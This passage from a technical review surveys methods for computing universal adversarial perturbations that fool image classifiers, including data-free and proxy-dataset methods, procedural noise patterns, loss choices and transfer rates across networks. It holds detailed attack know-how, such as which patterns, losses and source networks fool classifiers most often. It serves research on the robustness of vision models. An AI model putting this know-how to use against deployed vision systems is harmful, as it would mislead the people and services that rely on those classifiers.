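The experiments don't show that the crops work because of their semantic content. Enlarging part of δ makes its details coarser, so crops of different sizes give a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, much like jigsaws of varied frequency, and this mixture could also explain why they work. DenseNet-121 did give different labels to different crops, but a network assigns a label to any input, including noise. Lee and colleagues could separate the two explanations by running the same search with enlarged crops from jigsaws, or from a perturbation with its fine structure scrambled.

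The method isn't very sensitive to its settings. With one crop per step instead of ten, it still outperformed the other data-free methods on the validation images. Among the transformation settings, only extreme enlargement, by a factor of up to 8, clearly hurt performance.

The next table compares the white-box fooling rates of the three methods with those of Cosine-UAP trained on real images.

| Method and input | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Mean |
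|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine-UAP, jigsaws | 91.07% | 87.57% | 89.48% | 86.81% | 65.35% | 84.06% |
| AT-UAP, adapted noise | 96.66% | 82.60% | 94.50% | 92.85% | 73.15% | 87.95% |
| PSP-UAP, crops of δ | 91.77% | 81.43% | 96.26% | 94.65% | 85.65% | 89.95% |
| Cosine-UAP, ImageNet images | 96.5% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 94.20% |

None of the methods that work without photographs is best on every network. Jigsaws work best on GoogLeNet, adapted noise on AlexNet, and PSP-UAP's crops on the other three. PSP-UAP's largest advantage is on ResNet-152, where it comes within 5 points of Cosine-UAP with real images. The methods differ in their losses as well as their inputs, so the table can't show how much of that advantage comes from the crops. Running Cosine-UAP on the crops, or PSP-UAP's loss on jigsaws, would help separate the effect of the inputs from that of the losses.

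The good results are also limited to convolutional networks. On ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional design, PSP-UAP fooled the network on 86.57% of images, compared with 40.71% for TRM-UAP. On DeiT3, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, PSP-UAP fooled the network on only 9.54% of images even with access to its weights, about the rate for random noise on the older networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that both methods fail because they were designed with convolutional networks in mind.

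JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, also weakens the perturbations. After compression, PSP-UAP's white-box rate on ResNet-152 fell from 85.65% to 58.61%. TRM-UAP's rate fell by almost the same amount, from 67.46% to 39.94%.

### Patterns that need neither data nor a model

Some repetitive patterns fool networks without any optimisation. The attacker needs no images, weights or outputs from the target, only a program that draws the pattern. Several groups have tested how well this works, but with different pixel bounds and measures of success.

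Zhang and colleagues tested horizontal stripes, vertical stripes and checkerboards on eight ImageNet networks. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (25.5 grey levels), about two and a half times the usual bound. They reported accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Pattern added | Average accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 67.3% |
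| Horizontal stripes | 35.9% |
| Vertical stripes | 32.3% |
| Checkerboard | 25.3% |

The checkerboard did better than a much more elaborate attack, which collects a small set of images, trains a substitute network on them and computes a separate perturbation for each image. That attack left an average accuracy of 31.2%. The checkerboard's effect varied widely between networks, leaving MobileNet v2 with 2.3% accuracy and SENet with 50.5%. An accuracy of 25.3% would correspond to a fooling rate of 74.7% only if the networks had labelled every clean image correctly.

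Zhang and colleagues lowered the average accuracy further, to 20.8%, by removing fine detail from each photograph before adding the checkerboard. The total change stayed within the bound but varied from image to image, so this version is not strictly a universal perturbation.

At a bound of 16, they also tested a checkerboard of 16-by-16-pixel squares against three defences for Inception v3. The error rates were 72.8%, 53.4% and 57.1%. An earlier universal perturbation, optimised to defeat defences, had reached 70.4%, 45.4% and 43.2%. The patterns also affect networks that perform other tasks. One segmentation network's score for overlap with the correct regions fell from 67.4 to 20.3.

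Patterns from computer graphics have a similar effect. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested procedural noise, which graphics programs use to generate textures from a few settings. They used two kinds:

- Perlin noise starts with random slopes at the points of a grid and blends them smoothly into hills and valleys. Co and colleagues then applied a sine function to the heights, which turns the landscape into winding bands.
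- Gabor noise scatters many copies of a small striped patch across the image and adds them up. Each patch is a wave that fades out from its centre.

They drew 1,000 patterns of each kind with random settings and tested them at a bound of 16 on 5,000 validation images. On Inception v3, the median error rate was 57.7% with Perlin noise and 49.1% with Gabor noise, compared with 27.0% with random noise. These figures count every wrong label, and the network mislabels 22.3% of the clean images, so Perlin noise added about 35 percentage points of error and random noise about 5.

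One Perlin pattern caused error rates of 86.7% on VGG-19, 77.4% on ResNet-50 and 73.2% on Inception v3. It was less effective on a version of Inception ResNet v2 trained to resist adversarial examples, but still raised the error rate from 20.1% to 45.9%. The paper also gives a rate of 98.3% for VGG-19, but this is the share of images that were mislabeled under at least one of the 1,000 Perlin patterns. An attacker could reach that rate only by trying different patterns on each image and checking the network's output.

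Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019) measured the fooling rate itself in a later paper, *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*. They tested 1,000 Gabor patterns at a bound of 12, with all the stripes in each pattern running in the same direction.

| Network | Random noise, median | Gabor noise, median | Gabor noise, middle half of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 13.2% | 34.9% | 32.8–36.9% |
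| ResNet-50 | 25.8% | 46.8% | 44.3–50.1% |
| VGG-19 | 21.0% | 55.5% | 49.3–61.5% |

The random noise here is stronger than the noise in the GD-UAP tests, which fooled VGG-19 only 8.40% of the time. Its bound is higher, and every entry is either −12 or 12. Even so, the typical Gabor pattern fooled VGG-19 more than twice as often as this noise. It also exceeded the 40.68% that GD-UAP reached on that network with no prior, at a slightly lower bound of 10. GD-UAP had access to the network's weights, while the Gabor patterns used no information about the network.

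The direction of the stripes and how quickly each patch fades made little difference, so an attacker doesn't need to choose them carefully. The ten patterns that worked best on VGG-19 fooled it on 69.7% to 71.4% of images. They also fooled the other two networks more often than the average pattern did, which suggests that the networks share some weaknesses. But Co and colleagues found those ten by testing all 1,000 patterns on VGG-19. An attacker who can't test patterns on any network should expect a result closer to the median.

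## Real images from an unrelated dataset

Early evidence suggested that photographs from another source were poor substitutes for the training images, even though they have the natural edges and textures that jigsaws only imitate. Mopuri and colleagues ran the first method on 10,000 photographs from Places-205, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and bedrooms, and tested the resulting perturbations on networks trained on ImageNet. The fooling rate was 73.09% on CaffeNet and 28.17% on GoogLeNet, compared with 93.1% and 78.5% when the method used ImageNet images.

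In the reverse test, using ImageNet photographs to attack networks trained on Places-205 gave fooling rates of 77.21% on CaffeNet and 52.53% on GoogLeNet. GD-UAP reached 88.61% and 83.37% using only the range prior.

Mopuri and colleagues concluded that any method that pushes images across class boundaries needs samples from the target's training distribution. Mopuri and Garg had already argued that the first method was closely tied to that distribution, because its fooling rate rose with the number of training images. That argument is weak, since a larger sample would probably help even if any photographs would work.

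Zhang and colleagues (2020) fooled GoogLeNet on 76.4% of images with a perturbation made using scenes from Places365, a later version of the same collection. They used a different algorithm, based on an analysis of how a network responds to an image and a perturbation together.

### Which input determines the output

The analysis takes two inputs, a and b, and adds them pixel by pixel. The network computes logits for a, for b and for the sum. Zhang and colleagues then measure how closely the logits of the sum follow those of each input, using the Pearson correlation. For two lists of logits u and v with means ū and v̄, this is

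r(u, v) = Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √( Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)² × Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)² ).

It is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Suppose a network with four classes gives these logits:

| Input | Logits | Label | Correlation with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image a | (3, 1, −1, −3) | First class | 0.32 |
| Perturbation b | (−1, 3, −3, 1) | Second class | 0.95 |
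| Sum a + b | (0, 10, −10, 0) | Second class | 1 |

The logits for the sum of the image and the perturbation correlate much more strongly with the perturbation's logits than with the image's, and the model gives the sum the same label as the perturbation alone. Unlike the cosine similarity in Cosine-UAP, this correlation stays the same if every logit rises by the same amount.

Zhang and colleagues checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of photographs with VGG-19. In 445 pairs, the sum got the label of one of the two photographs, and the correlation identified the right one in 96% of those pairs. The other 555 sums got a label that matched neither photograph. In those cases the two correlations were closer, so neither photograph clearly dominated.

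They then added different perturbations to photographs. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples*, give these results for VGG-19 and a photograph of a lorikeet, a kind of parrot:

| Added to the photograph | Correlation of sum with photograph | Correlation of sum with added input | Label of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | Lorikeet (99.98%) |
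| Universal perturbation, any new label | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier (6.19%) |
| Universal perturbation for "sea lion" | 0.06 | 0.95 | Sea lion (100%) |
| Perturbation for this photograph, any new label | 0.95 | −0.01 | Macaw (50.09%) |
| Perturbation for this photograph, for "sea lion" | 0.62 | 0.25 | Sea lion (8.39%) |

The output depends mostly on the photograph when noise is added, but mostly on the perturbation when a universal perturbation is added. The photograph then has as little influence as the noise did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation has features of its own and that images "behave like noise" to it. A perturbation made for one photograph, however, has little influence by itself and changes the label only in combination with that photograph.

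Universal perturbations do not change the label of every photograph. A picture of a pineapple kept its label under both kinds, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.85 between the photograph and the sum. It also dominated a photograph of a jeep when the two were added together.

If the photographs used to compute a perturbation serve only as a background, their subject should not matter, and photographs from any source should work. But photographs are not literally interchangeable with noise, which works badly as a background. Zhang and colleagues used Gaussian noise to compute a perturbation meant to make VGG-19 label photographs "sea lion". It changed 33.5% of labels, none of them to "sea lion", and the network labelled the perturbation alone "zebra". When they used plain white images instead, the network did label the perturbation alone "sea lion", but it gave that label to only 0.1% of perturbed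 photographs. Apparently a perturbation has to be computed against the kind of interference that photographs cause, whatever the photographs show.

### How the proxy method works

Zhang and colleagues later referred to the method as DF-UAP. It works as follows:

1. Set δ to zero and choose a class t, such as "sea lion".
2. Draw 32 photographs at random from the proxy dataset and add δ to each.
3. Compute the loss for each photograph and average the gradients with respect to δ.
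4. Update δ with the Adam optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.005.
5. Bring δ back within the bound of 10.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after 1,000 rounds.

For step 5, the printed algorithm divides δ by its largest entry and multiplies the result by 10. If the largest entry is 20 and another is 8, this turns them into 10 and 4, whereas clipping would leave the 8 unchanged.

The loss for making the network choose class t is

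L_target = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x + δ) − zₜ(x + δ), −κ ),

where z stands for the logits and Zhang and colleagues set κ to 10. If the target class has a logit of 5 and the highest other logit is 12, the loss is 7. It falls as the target catches up and stops at −10, when the target leads by 10. From then on, that photograph has no influence on the search, so the gradient comes from photographs that still resist.

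This loss has two versions. The first raises the target's logit and lowers the highest other logit. The second raises the target's logit and uses the others only to decide when to stop. Zhang and colleagues chose the second because they thought changing other logits might interfere with the features of the target class. In a test with "sea lion" as the target, the second version changed more labels overall on all five networks, but the first sent more images to the target class on three of them.

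For an attacker who wants any change of label, the loss is

L_any = max( z_c(x + δ) − maxᵢ≠c zᵢ(x + δ), −κ ),

where c is the image's correct class. It pushes the logit of the correct class below that of some other class. Zhang and colleagues state that this loss requires the original training data. A proxy photograph may indeed show something for which the network has no class, but the attacker could use the network's own label for c instead, as later researchers did.

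### Results for different proxy datasets

Zhang and colleagues used each of four datasets to compute perturbations for eight target classes, then tested the perturbations on ImageNet. In the table, the first number is the usual fooling rate, and the second is the share of all test images that the network assigned to the target class. Both are averages over the eight classes.

| Images used | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
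|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.9 / 48.6% | 77.7 / 59.9% | 92.5 / 75.0% | 91.6 / 71.6% | 80.8 / 66.3% |
| COCO | 89.9 / 47.2% | 76.8 / 59.8% | 92.2 / 75.1% | 91.6 / 68.8% | 79.9 / 65.7% |
| Pascal VOC | 88.9 / 46.9% | 76.7 / 58.9% | 92.2 / 74.7% | 90.5 / 68.8% | 79.1 / 65.2% |
| Places365 | 90.0 / 42.6% | 76.4 / 60.0% | 92.1 / 73.4% | 91.5 / 64.5% | 78.0 / 62.5% |

(The 75.1% for COCO on VGG-16 looks like a slip, since the eight separate results average 73.9%.)

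COCO and Pascal VOC show everyday objects such as dogs and buses, which ImageNet also contains, so they are unrelated only in that other people collected them for other purposes. Places365 is a harder test because its pictures are of scenes. Even so, using it instead of ImageNet lowered the fooling rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

The choice of dataset matters somewhat more when the attacker wants a particular label. With Places365, the share of images sent to the target class on VGG-19 was 7.1 points lower than with ImageNet, but without one class, "fig", the gap would be about one point. The perturbation for "fig" changed 94.3% of labels, but only 24.3% of images were classified as "fig", compared with 74.4% when the method used ImageNet.

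Zhang and colleagues also attacked networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Making the perturbations with COCO images instead of CIFAR-100 images lowered the average fooling rate from 85.3% to 84.0% on VGG-16 but raised it from 89.4% to 90.8% on ResNet-20. The original images therefore have no consistent advantage for this method.

They do have an advantage when the attacker has very few images. The next table gives the fooling rate on VGG-16 and the share of images sent to the target class:

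| Number of images | Fooling rate, ImageNet | Fooling rate, Places365 | Sent to target class, ImageNet | Sent to target class, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.08% | 41.86% | 66.01% | 0.72% |
| 100 | 92.28% | 78.17% | 78.72% | 53.1% |
| 1,000 | 93.61% | 92.77% | 81.59% | 81.72% |
| All | 93.64% | 93.19% | 82.61% | 83.52% |

The gap at ten images is hard to explain if photographs are only a background. Ten ImageNet photographs may contain a wider range of textures than ten scenes, or the ten images drawn from Places365 may have been a poor sample. The gap matters little in practice, because 1,000 unrelated photographs are easy to get.

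### The cost of replacing ImageNet with COCO

The same paper's comparison with earlier methods suggests a much larger drop from using COCO instead of ImageNet, but its ImageNet figures come from the loss for any change of label and its COCO figures from the loss for a chosen class. The figures fall from 94.30% to 92.2% on VGG-16, from 88.94% to 76.8% on GoogLeNet, and from 90.08% to 79.9% on ResNet-152. The ImageNet results for a chosen class make it possible to separate the effect of the dataset from that of the loss.

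| Network | ImageNet, any label | ImageNet, chosen class | COCO, chosen class | Loss due to the objective | Loss due to the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.17% | 89.9% | 89.9% | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 88.94% | 77.7% | 76.8% | 11.2 | 0.9 |
| VGG-16 | 94.30% | 92.5% | 92.2% | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| VGG-19 | 94.98% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 90.08% | 80.8% | 79.9% | 9.3 | 0.9 |

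On average, aiming for a chosen class lowers the fooling rate by 6.4 points, and switching to COCO lowers it by 0.4. An attacker who doesn't care about the new label can offset part of the 6.4-point drop by picking a class that works well. With COCO images and "rock python" as the target class, the fooling rate was 83.0% on GoogLeNet and 83.1% on ResNet-152.

Zhang and colleagues used the loss for any change of label only with ImageNet, so these figures don't establish how much switching to COCO would weaken attacks trained with that loss. Two later papers provide evidence on attacks meant to cause any change of label.

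### Making the perturbation decide the label

Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, turned the observation about correlations into an objective. They look for a perturbation that makes the network respond to every perturbed image as it does to the perturbation alone, by minimising

Loss = 1 − cos( z(δ), z(x + δ) ).

The method needs no labels or target class. The search converges on a class, which Ye and colleagues call the dominant class. For VGG-19 it was "common iguana" with both ImageNet and COCO, and the network labelled the pattern alone "common iguana" with 100% confidence. For VGG-16 the dominant class was "sock" with ImageNet and "church" with COCO, so the choice of images can affect the dominant class even when the fooling rate hardly changes.

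Ye and colleagues used three sets of images: 40,000 from the ImageNet validation set, about 118,000 from COCO, and 4,000 that they generated with BigGAN, a generative model. They tested the perturbations on the remaining 10,000 validation images.

| Network | ImageNet | COCO | BigGAN images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.79% | 96.49% | 93.61% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.45% | 90.25% | 86.65% |
| VGG-16 | 97.40% | 97.44% | 95.44% |
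| VGG-19 | 97.45% | 97.30% | 94.78% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.38% | 94.44% | 91.69% |
| ResNet-152 | 94.17% | 93.45% | 82.62% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.61% | 91.14% | 80.61% |

Using COCO images instead of the training data lowered the fooling rate by less than one point on six of the seven networks and by 4.47 points on DenseNet-121. On GoogLeNet, where the first method's fooling rate had fallen to 28.17% with unrelated photographs, the drop was only 0.20 points.

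The generated images did worse, especially on ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. Ye and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of variety, because the BigGAN images covered only four of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. That is plausible, though the images could also lack some of the detail of real photographs. Testing 4,000 real photographs from the same four classes would separate the two explanations. The BigGAN images also aren't fully independent of the training data, because BigGAN was trained on ImageNet.

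The effect of the generated images also depended on the method. When Ye and colleagues ran DF-UAP on them, its fooling rate on ResNet-152 was 79.24%, only 0.66 points lower than with COCO. The fooling rate of their own method fell by 10.83 points in the same comparison but was still higher than DF-UAP's.

Ye and colleagues also measured the dominance ratio, the share of perturbed images that get the same label as the perturbation alone. This ratio depends more on the choice of images than the fooling rate does. On VGG-19, it was 92.93% for the perturbation made with ImageNet images, 87.89% with COCO and 55.27% with BigGAN. The BigGAN perturbation still changed 94.78% of labels, so a perturbation can fool a network on nearly all images while sending only slightly more than half of them to one class.

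### Which losses depend on the training images

Where Ye and colleagues tested one loss, Weng and colleagues compared six, using 20,000 images from either ImageNet or COCO and keeping the other settings the same. They optimised δ directly in one set of runs and trained a generator in the other. The generator takes a photograph as input and makes a different perturbation for each one, so its perturbations aren't universal in the usual sense. The table gives average fooling rates over VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

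| What the loss does | Direct: ImageNet | Direct: COCO | Generator: ImageNet | Generator: COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises activations, as in GD-UAP | 89.97% | 90.02% | 92.18% | 93.37% |
| Lowers the cosine between logits, as in Cosine-UAP | 96.11% | 95.56% | 95.59% | 96.07% |
| Pushes the original label's logit below another, up to a margin | 88.25% | 77.50% | 97.91% | 96.72% |
| Lowers the original label's probability | 94.21% | 93.27% | 98.95% | 98.86% |
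| Raises the least likely label's probability | 87.93% | 85.44% | 87.77% | 85.87% |
| Lowers the original label's probability, using changes in logits | 94.20% | 93.96% | 98.49% | 95.85% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that the training data barely affect the attack. This fits most of the table, but not the margin loss in direct optimisation, where using COCO lowered the result by 10.75 points on average and by 14.41 on ResNet-50. The margin loss is essentially the one that Zhang and colleagues thought would require the original training data, except that Weng and colleagues use the network's own label for c. Zhang and colleagues were partly right, since the loss still works with COCO but much less well.

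This may be because a photograph stops contributing to the margin loss's gradient once another class leads the original label by the chosen margin. With the other five losses, it keeps contributing after the label has changed. If a network has no suitable class for what a COCO photograph shows, its top two logits may be close together, so a weak perturbation is enough to change the label. Many proxy photographs could then stop contributing early, before δ is strong enough to fool the network on ImageNet images. Weng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

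The explanation does fit the results for attacks that aim for a chosen class. Targeted losses can also use a margin, but the network's uncertainty about an unfamiliar photograph does not bring that photograph closer to a chosen class such as "sea lion". In Weng and colleagues' targeted tests, perturbations made with the margin loss sent 78.09% of images to the target class when trained on ImageNet and 78.37% when trained on COCO.

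### Why the first method failed on unrelated images

The later results contradict the general conclusion of Mopuri and colleagues. Several of the losses that worked with COCO are designed to change the network's output directly, which is the kind of objective Mopuri's group thought would need training images. The failure on Places-205 is therefore a weakness of the first method, not evidence that universal perturbations need the original images.

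Zhang and colleagues draw a more specific conclusion. They set the first method's results on Places-205 beside their own with proxy datasets and argue that a method doesn't need to exploit the shape of the decision boundary. Their results support that, but they don't show that relying on the boundary caused the first method's failure, because the two methods differ in at least three ways:

- **The step.** The first method computes the smallest change that moves a photograph across the nearest boundary. DF-UAP raises the logit of one class for every photograph.
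- **The averaging.** The first method handles one photograph at a time and adds each change to δ. DF-UAP averages the gradients of 32 photographs and uses Adam, which also smooths the updates over time.
- **The stopping rule.** The first method skips photographs whose labels have already changed and ends when the fooling rate on its own images is high enough. DF-UAP always runs for 1,000 rounds.

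Any of these could make the first method sensitive to the choice of images. The nearest boundary for a kitchen may lie in a direction that has little effect on a photograph of a dog. Working on one photograph at a time gives more weight to each photograph's quirks, which averaging would partly cancel out. The stopping rule could cause the same problem as the margin loss. If GoogLeNet is unsure about scenes, δ may reach the required fooling rate on Places-205 while still too weak for ImageNet.

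A controlled test could separate these causes. It would use one network, preferably GoogLeNet, with 10,000 photographs from ImageNet and 10,000 from Places365. For each set, it would try both kinds of step with photographs processed one at a time and in batches of 32. Every run would process the same number of photographs, with no skipping or early stopping. Two more runs, one per set, would use the first method exactly as published. All the runs should use the same software, since GD-UAP's results varied widely between setups.

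The important result for each version would be the gap between the two image sets, regardless of the overall fooling rate. If the gap disappeared when the first method ran for a fixed length without skipping, the stopping rule would be responsible. If it disappeared only with batches, the cause would be handling photographs one at a time. If it remained with batches but disappeared when the step changed, the cause would be the use of the nearest boundary.

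## How far the perturbations carry over to other networks

White-box results are a poor guide to how well a perturbation transfers. SGA-UAP, the gradient-aggregation method from 2023, uses real training images and fools ResNet-152 on 94.04% of images, compared with 85.65% for PSP-UAP. Lee and colleagues report that, against four other networks, the same perturbations have an average fooling rate of 69.1% for SGA-UAP and 77.7% for PSP-UAP.

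### Reading a transfer table

The table shows PSP-UAP's fooling rates, each the mean of five runs. Rows are source models, columns are target models, and brackets mark white-box results.

| Source | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | (91.77%) | 66.00% | 76.56% | 74.07% | 49.20% | 66.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 65.22% | (81.43%) | 78.43% | 79.26% | 57.63% | 70.1% |
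| VGG-16 | 50.40% | 64.89% | (96.26%) | 92.60% | 74.10% | 70.5% |
| VGG-19 | 48.93% | 58.83% | 94.55% | (94.65%) | 67.13% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 58.82% | 76.00% | 88.59% | 87.35% | (85.65%) | 77.7% |
| Mean as a target | 55.8% | 66.4% | 84.5% | 83.3% | 62.0% | 70.4% |

A perturbation computed on ResNet-152 fools GoogLeNet on 76.00% of images, but one computed on GoogLeNet fools ResNet-152 on only 57.63%, so it matters which network is the source and which is the target. Liu and colleagues' caption for the TRM-UAP transfer table describes the rows as targets, but Lee and colleagues reprint the same numbers with the rows as sources. The second reading is almost certainly right, because it makes the two VGG networks easy to fool and AlexNet hard to fool, as in the other methods' results.

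Published averages usually include the white-box figure, which can hide differences in transfer. With ResNet-152 as the source, Mopuri and colleagues list averages of 53.73% for class impressions and 53.27% for the first method, but without the white-box figures these fall to 52.3% and 47.1%. Lee and colleagues point out that, with GoogLeNet as the source, TRM-UAP leads PSP-UAP by 72.78% to 72.39% in the published averages but trails by 69.6% to 70.1% on the other four networks. All averages below exclude the white-box figure.

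### The early methods

Mopuri and Garg tested Fast Feature Fool on every pairing of five networks and got a mean black-box rate of 41.31%, compared with 8% to 13% for random noise. GD-UAP with the range prior averages 45.13%, but its tests also include ResNet-152, which was a poor source and a difficult target for that method. On the five networks that both methods attacked, GD-UAP averages 50.2%, so its improvement over Fast Feature Fool is about 9 points instead of 4.

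Class impressions raised the average fooling rate to 56.12% on the same six networks as GD-UAP. They did better than GD-UAP from five of the six source networks, with the largest lead from GoogLeNet (55.2% against 42.9%). GD-UAP did better from VGG-16 (62.4% against 57.3%) and when ResNet-152 was the target (an average of 52.5% against 46.5%).

Mopuri and colleagues then trained one generator against CaffeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 together. Its perturbations fooled the other three networks, VGG-F, GoogLeNet and VGG-19, on 68.52% of images on average, compared with 61.46% for the best generator trained against a single network. But an attacker who picked the best single source for each target would have reached 67.0%, using CaffeNet against VGG-F and VGG-16 against GoogLeNet and VGG-19. The main benefit of combining sources here is therefore that the attacker doesn't need to know which one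 suits the target.

### Recent methods with and without training images

The next table compares three data-free methods with two that use training images. AT-UAP-U and AT-UAP-S are the data-free and data-dependent versions of the same method. Each figure is the average over the four networks other than the source, recalculated from the results in Lee and colleagues' paper.

| Source | AT-UAP-U, no images | TRM-UAP, no images | PSP-UAP, no images | AT-UAP-S, training images | SGA-UAP, training images |
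|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.3% | 44.3% | 66.5% | 50.2% | 53.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 59.6% | 69.6% | 70.1% | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 56.6% | 63.1% | 70.5% | 59.5% | 62.0% |
| VGG-19 | 63.7% | 57.4% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 55.4% | 65.4% | 77.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Mean | 59.3% | 60.0% | 70.4% | 60.4% | 63.9% |

PSP-UAP transfers best from four of the five sources. From ResNet-152, it leads TRM-UAP by 12.3 points, much more than the variation between runs. The standard deviation across runs is at most 1.4 points for PSP-UAP and 0.8 for TRM-UAP on any of the four targets. From GoogLeNet, however, PSP-UAP leads by only 0.5 points, and only because it does better on AlexNet. TRM-UAP does slightly better on the other three targets.

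AT-UAP gives the cleanest comparison of attacks with and without training images. Using the images raises its average white-box rate by about 7 points but its average transfer rate by only about 1. The effect on transfer varies widely with the source model, with a gain of 12 points from ResNet-152 and a loss of 11 points from AlexNet. Training images therefore improve the attack on the source model fairly reliably, but not its transfer to other networks.

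A newer data-dependent method, DM-UAP, narrows PSP-UAP's lead. It is described in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The method slightly changes the source model's weights and the training images at each step, so that the perturbation has to work against many versions of both. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested it with 500 and with 10,000 training images, and reran SGA-UAP for comparison.

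| Source | SGA-UAP, 500 images | DM-UAP, 500 images | SGA-UAP, 10,000 images | DM-UAP, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 41.9% | 50.9% | 51.6% | 56.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 51.8% | 65.0% | 66.5% | 69.1% |
| VGG-16 | 50.5% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.7% |
| VGG-19 | 51.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% | 65.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 43.3% | 66.0% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Mean | 47.8% | 59.4% | 61.2% | 64.3% |

With 500 images, DM-UAP transfers about as well as TRM-UAP and AT-UAP-U do with none. PSP-UAP's average is 11 points higher than DM-UAP's with 500 images and 6 points higher than DM-UAP's with 10,000. But these results come from different experiments. SGA-UAP averages 63.9% in Lee and colleagues' table, where PSP-UAP leads it by 6.5 points, and 61.2% in this one, where DM-UAP with 10,000 images leads it by 3.1. Relative to SGA-UAP, PSP-UAP's lead over DM-UAP with 10,000 images is closer to 3 points than to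 6.

SGA-UAP beat PSP-UAP only when GoogLeNet was the source, and that result is also uncertain. SGA-UAP averaged 71.8% in the first table but 66.5% in the rerun, which is below PSP-UAP's 70.1%.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran DM-UAP on AlexNet and VGG-16 together. With 10,000 images, this fooled GoogLeNet, whose design differs from both, on 66.34% of images, compared with 57.18% using VGG-16 alone. The gain on ResNet-152 was only 1.5 points, and the rate on VGG-19, which closely resembles VGG-16, fell from 94.12% to 91.33%.

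### Good sources and resistant targets

The best source network depends on the method, so an attacker can't choose one by its design alone. With GD-UAP, ResNet-152 is the worst of six sources, with an average fooling rate of 32.6%, and perturbations from CaffeNet and VGG-F fool ResNet-152 more often than its own perturbation does. ResNet-152 is the best source for PSP-UAP, and GoogLeNet is the best for TRM-UAP. For SGA-UAP and DM-UAP, the best source is GoogLeNet in some experiments and ResNet-152 in others. AlexNet is the worst source for all three methods.

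The targets are more consistent. With PSP-UAP, the two VGG networks are the easiest to fool. The perturbation from ResNet-152 fools VGG-16 on 88.59% of images, more than the 85.65% on ResNet-152 itself. A high transfer rate can therefore reflect a fragile target as much as a good perturbation. AlexNet is the hardest of the five targets to fool with a perturbation made on another network, although it is easy to fool with access to its weights. The perturbation from AlexNet fools VGG-16 on 76.56% of images, but the one from VGG-16 fools AlexNet on only 50.40%.

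VGG-16 and VGG-19 have nearly the same design, which inflates the averages when either is the source. Without VGG-16 as a target, PSP-UAP's average from VGG-19 falls from 67.4% to 58.3%, and SGA-UAP's falls from 63.5% to 52.9%. Leaving out both attacks between the VGG networks lowers the overall average by 2.6 points for PSP-UAP and 3.4 for SGA-UAP. PSP-UAP's lead therefore doesn't come from this similarity. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design should expect results closer to the lower figures.

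Perturbations don't always transfer better between networks of the same family. In additional tests by Lee and colleagues, a PSP-UAP perturbation made with ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 on 60.90% of images but the two VGG networks on about 82%. The perturbation made with VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 more often, on 74.10% of images.

The same tests also used DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v3 and Inception-v3 as sources. Across all four sources, with eight targets each, PSP-UAP has an average fooling rate of 62.2%, against 49.6% for TRM-UAP. The gap is largest with MobileNet-v3 as the source (61.8% against 39.8%) and smallest with Inception-v3 (64.0% against 60.7%). These averages are lower than those for the original five networks partly because the added targets include Inception-v3. PSP-UAP perturbations made from the other three sources fooled it on only 42% to 51% of images.

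### Transformers and newer convolutional networks

Most of these networks were introduced between 2012 and 2017, so results on them may not apply to current designs. Lee and colleagues tested two newer ones, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer DeiT3. The last column gives the average over the original five networks.

| Source and method | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT3 | Original five networks |
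|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, TRM-UAP | (40.71%) | 10.10% | 34.67% |
| ConvNeXt-B, PSP-UAP | (86.57%) | 13.94% | 59.49% |
| DeiT3, TRM-UAP | 14.18% | (6.73%) | 36.01% |
| DeiT3, PSP-UAP | 19.98% | (9.54%) | 43.05% |

DeiT3, a transformer, resists both methods, whether or not the attacker has its weights. But the PSP-UAP perturbation computed on DeiT3 fools the older convolutional networks on 43.05% of images, over four times the rate on DeiT3 itself. Lee and colleagues didn't test perturbations from the older networks on ConvNeXt-B or DeiT3, so their results don't show how well an attacker with only a ResNet or a VGG would do against a current design.

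Results from data-dependent methods show that transformers can be useful sources of perturbations. DM-UAP perturbations made on four transformers fooled the original five networks at average rates of 39.50% to 54.58%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did not test transformers as targets.

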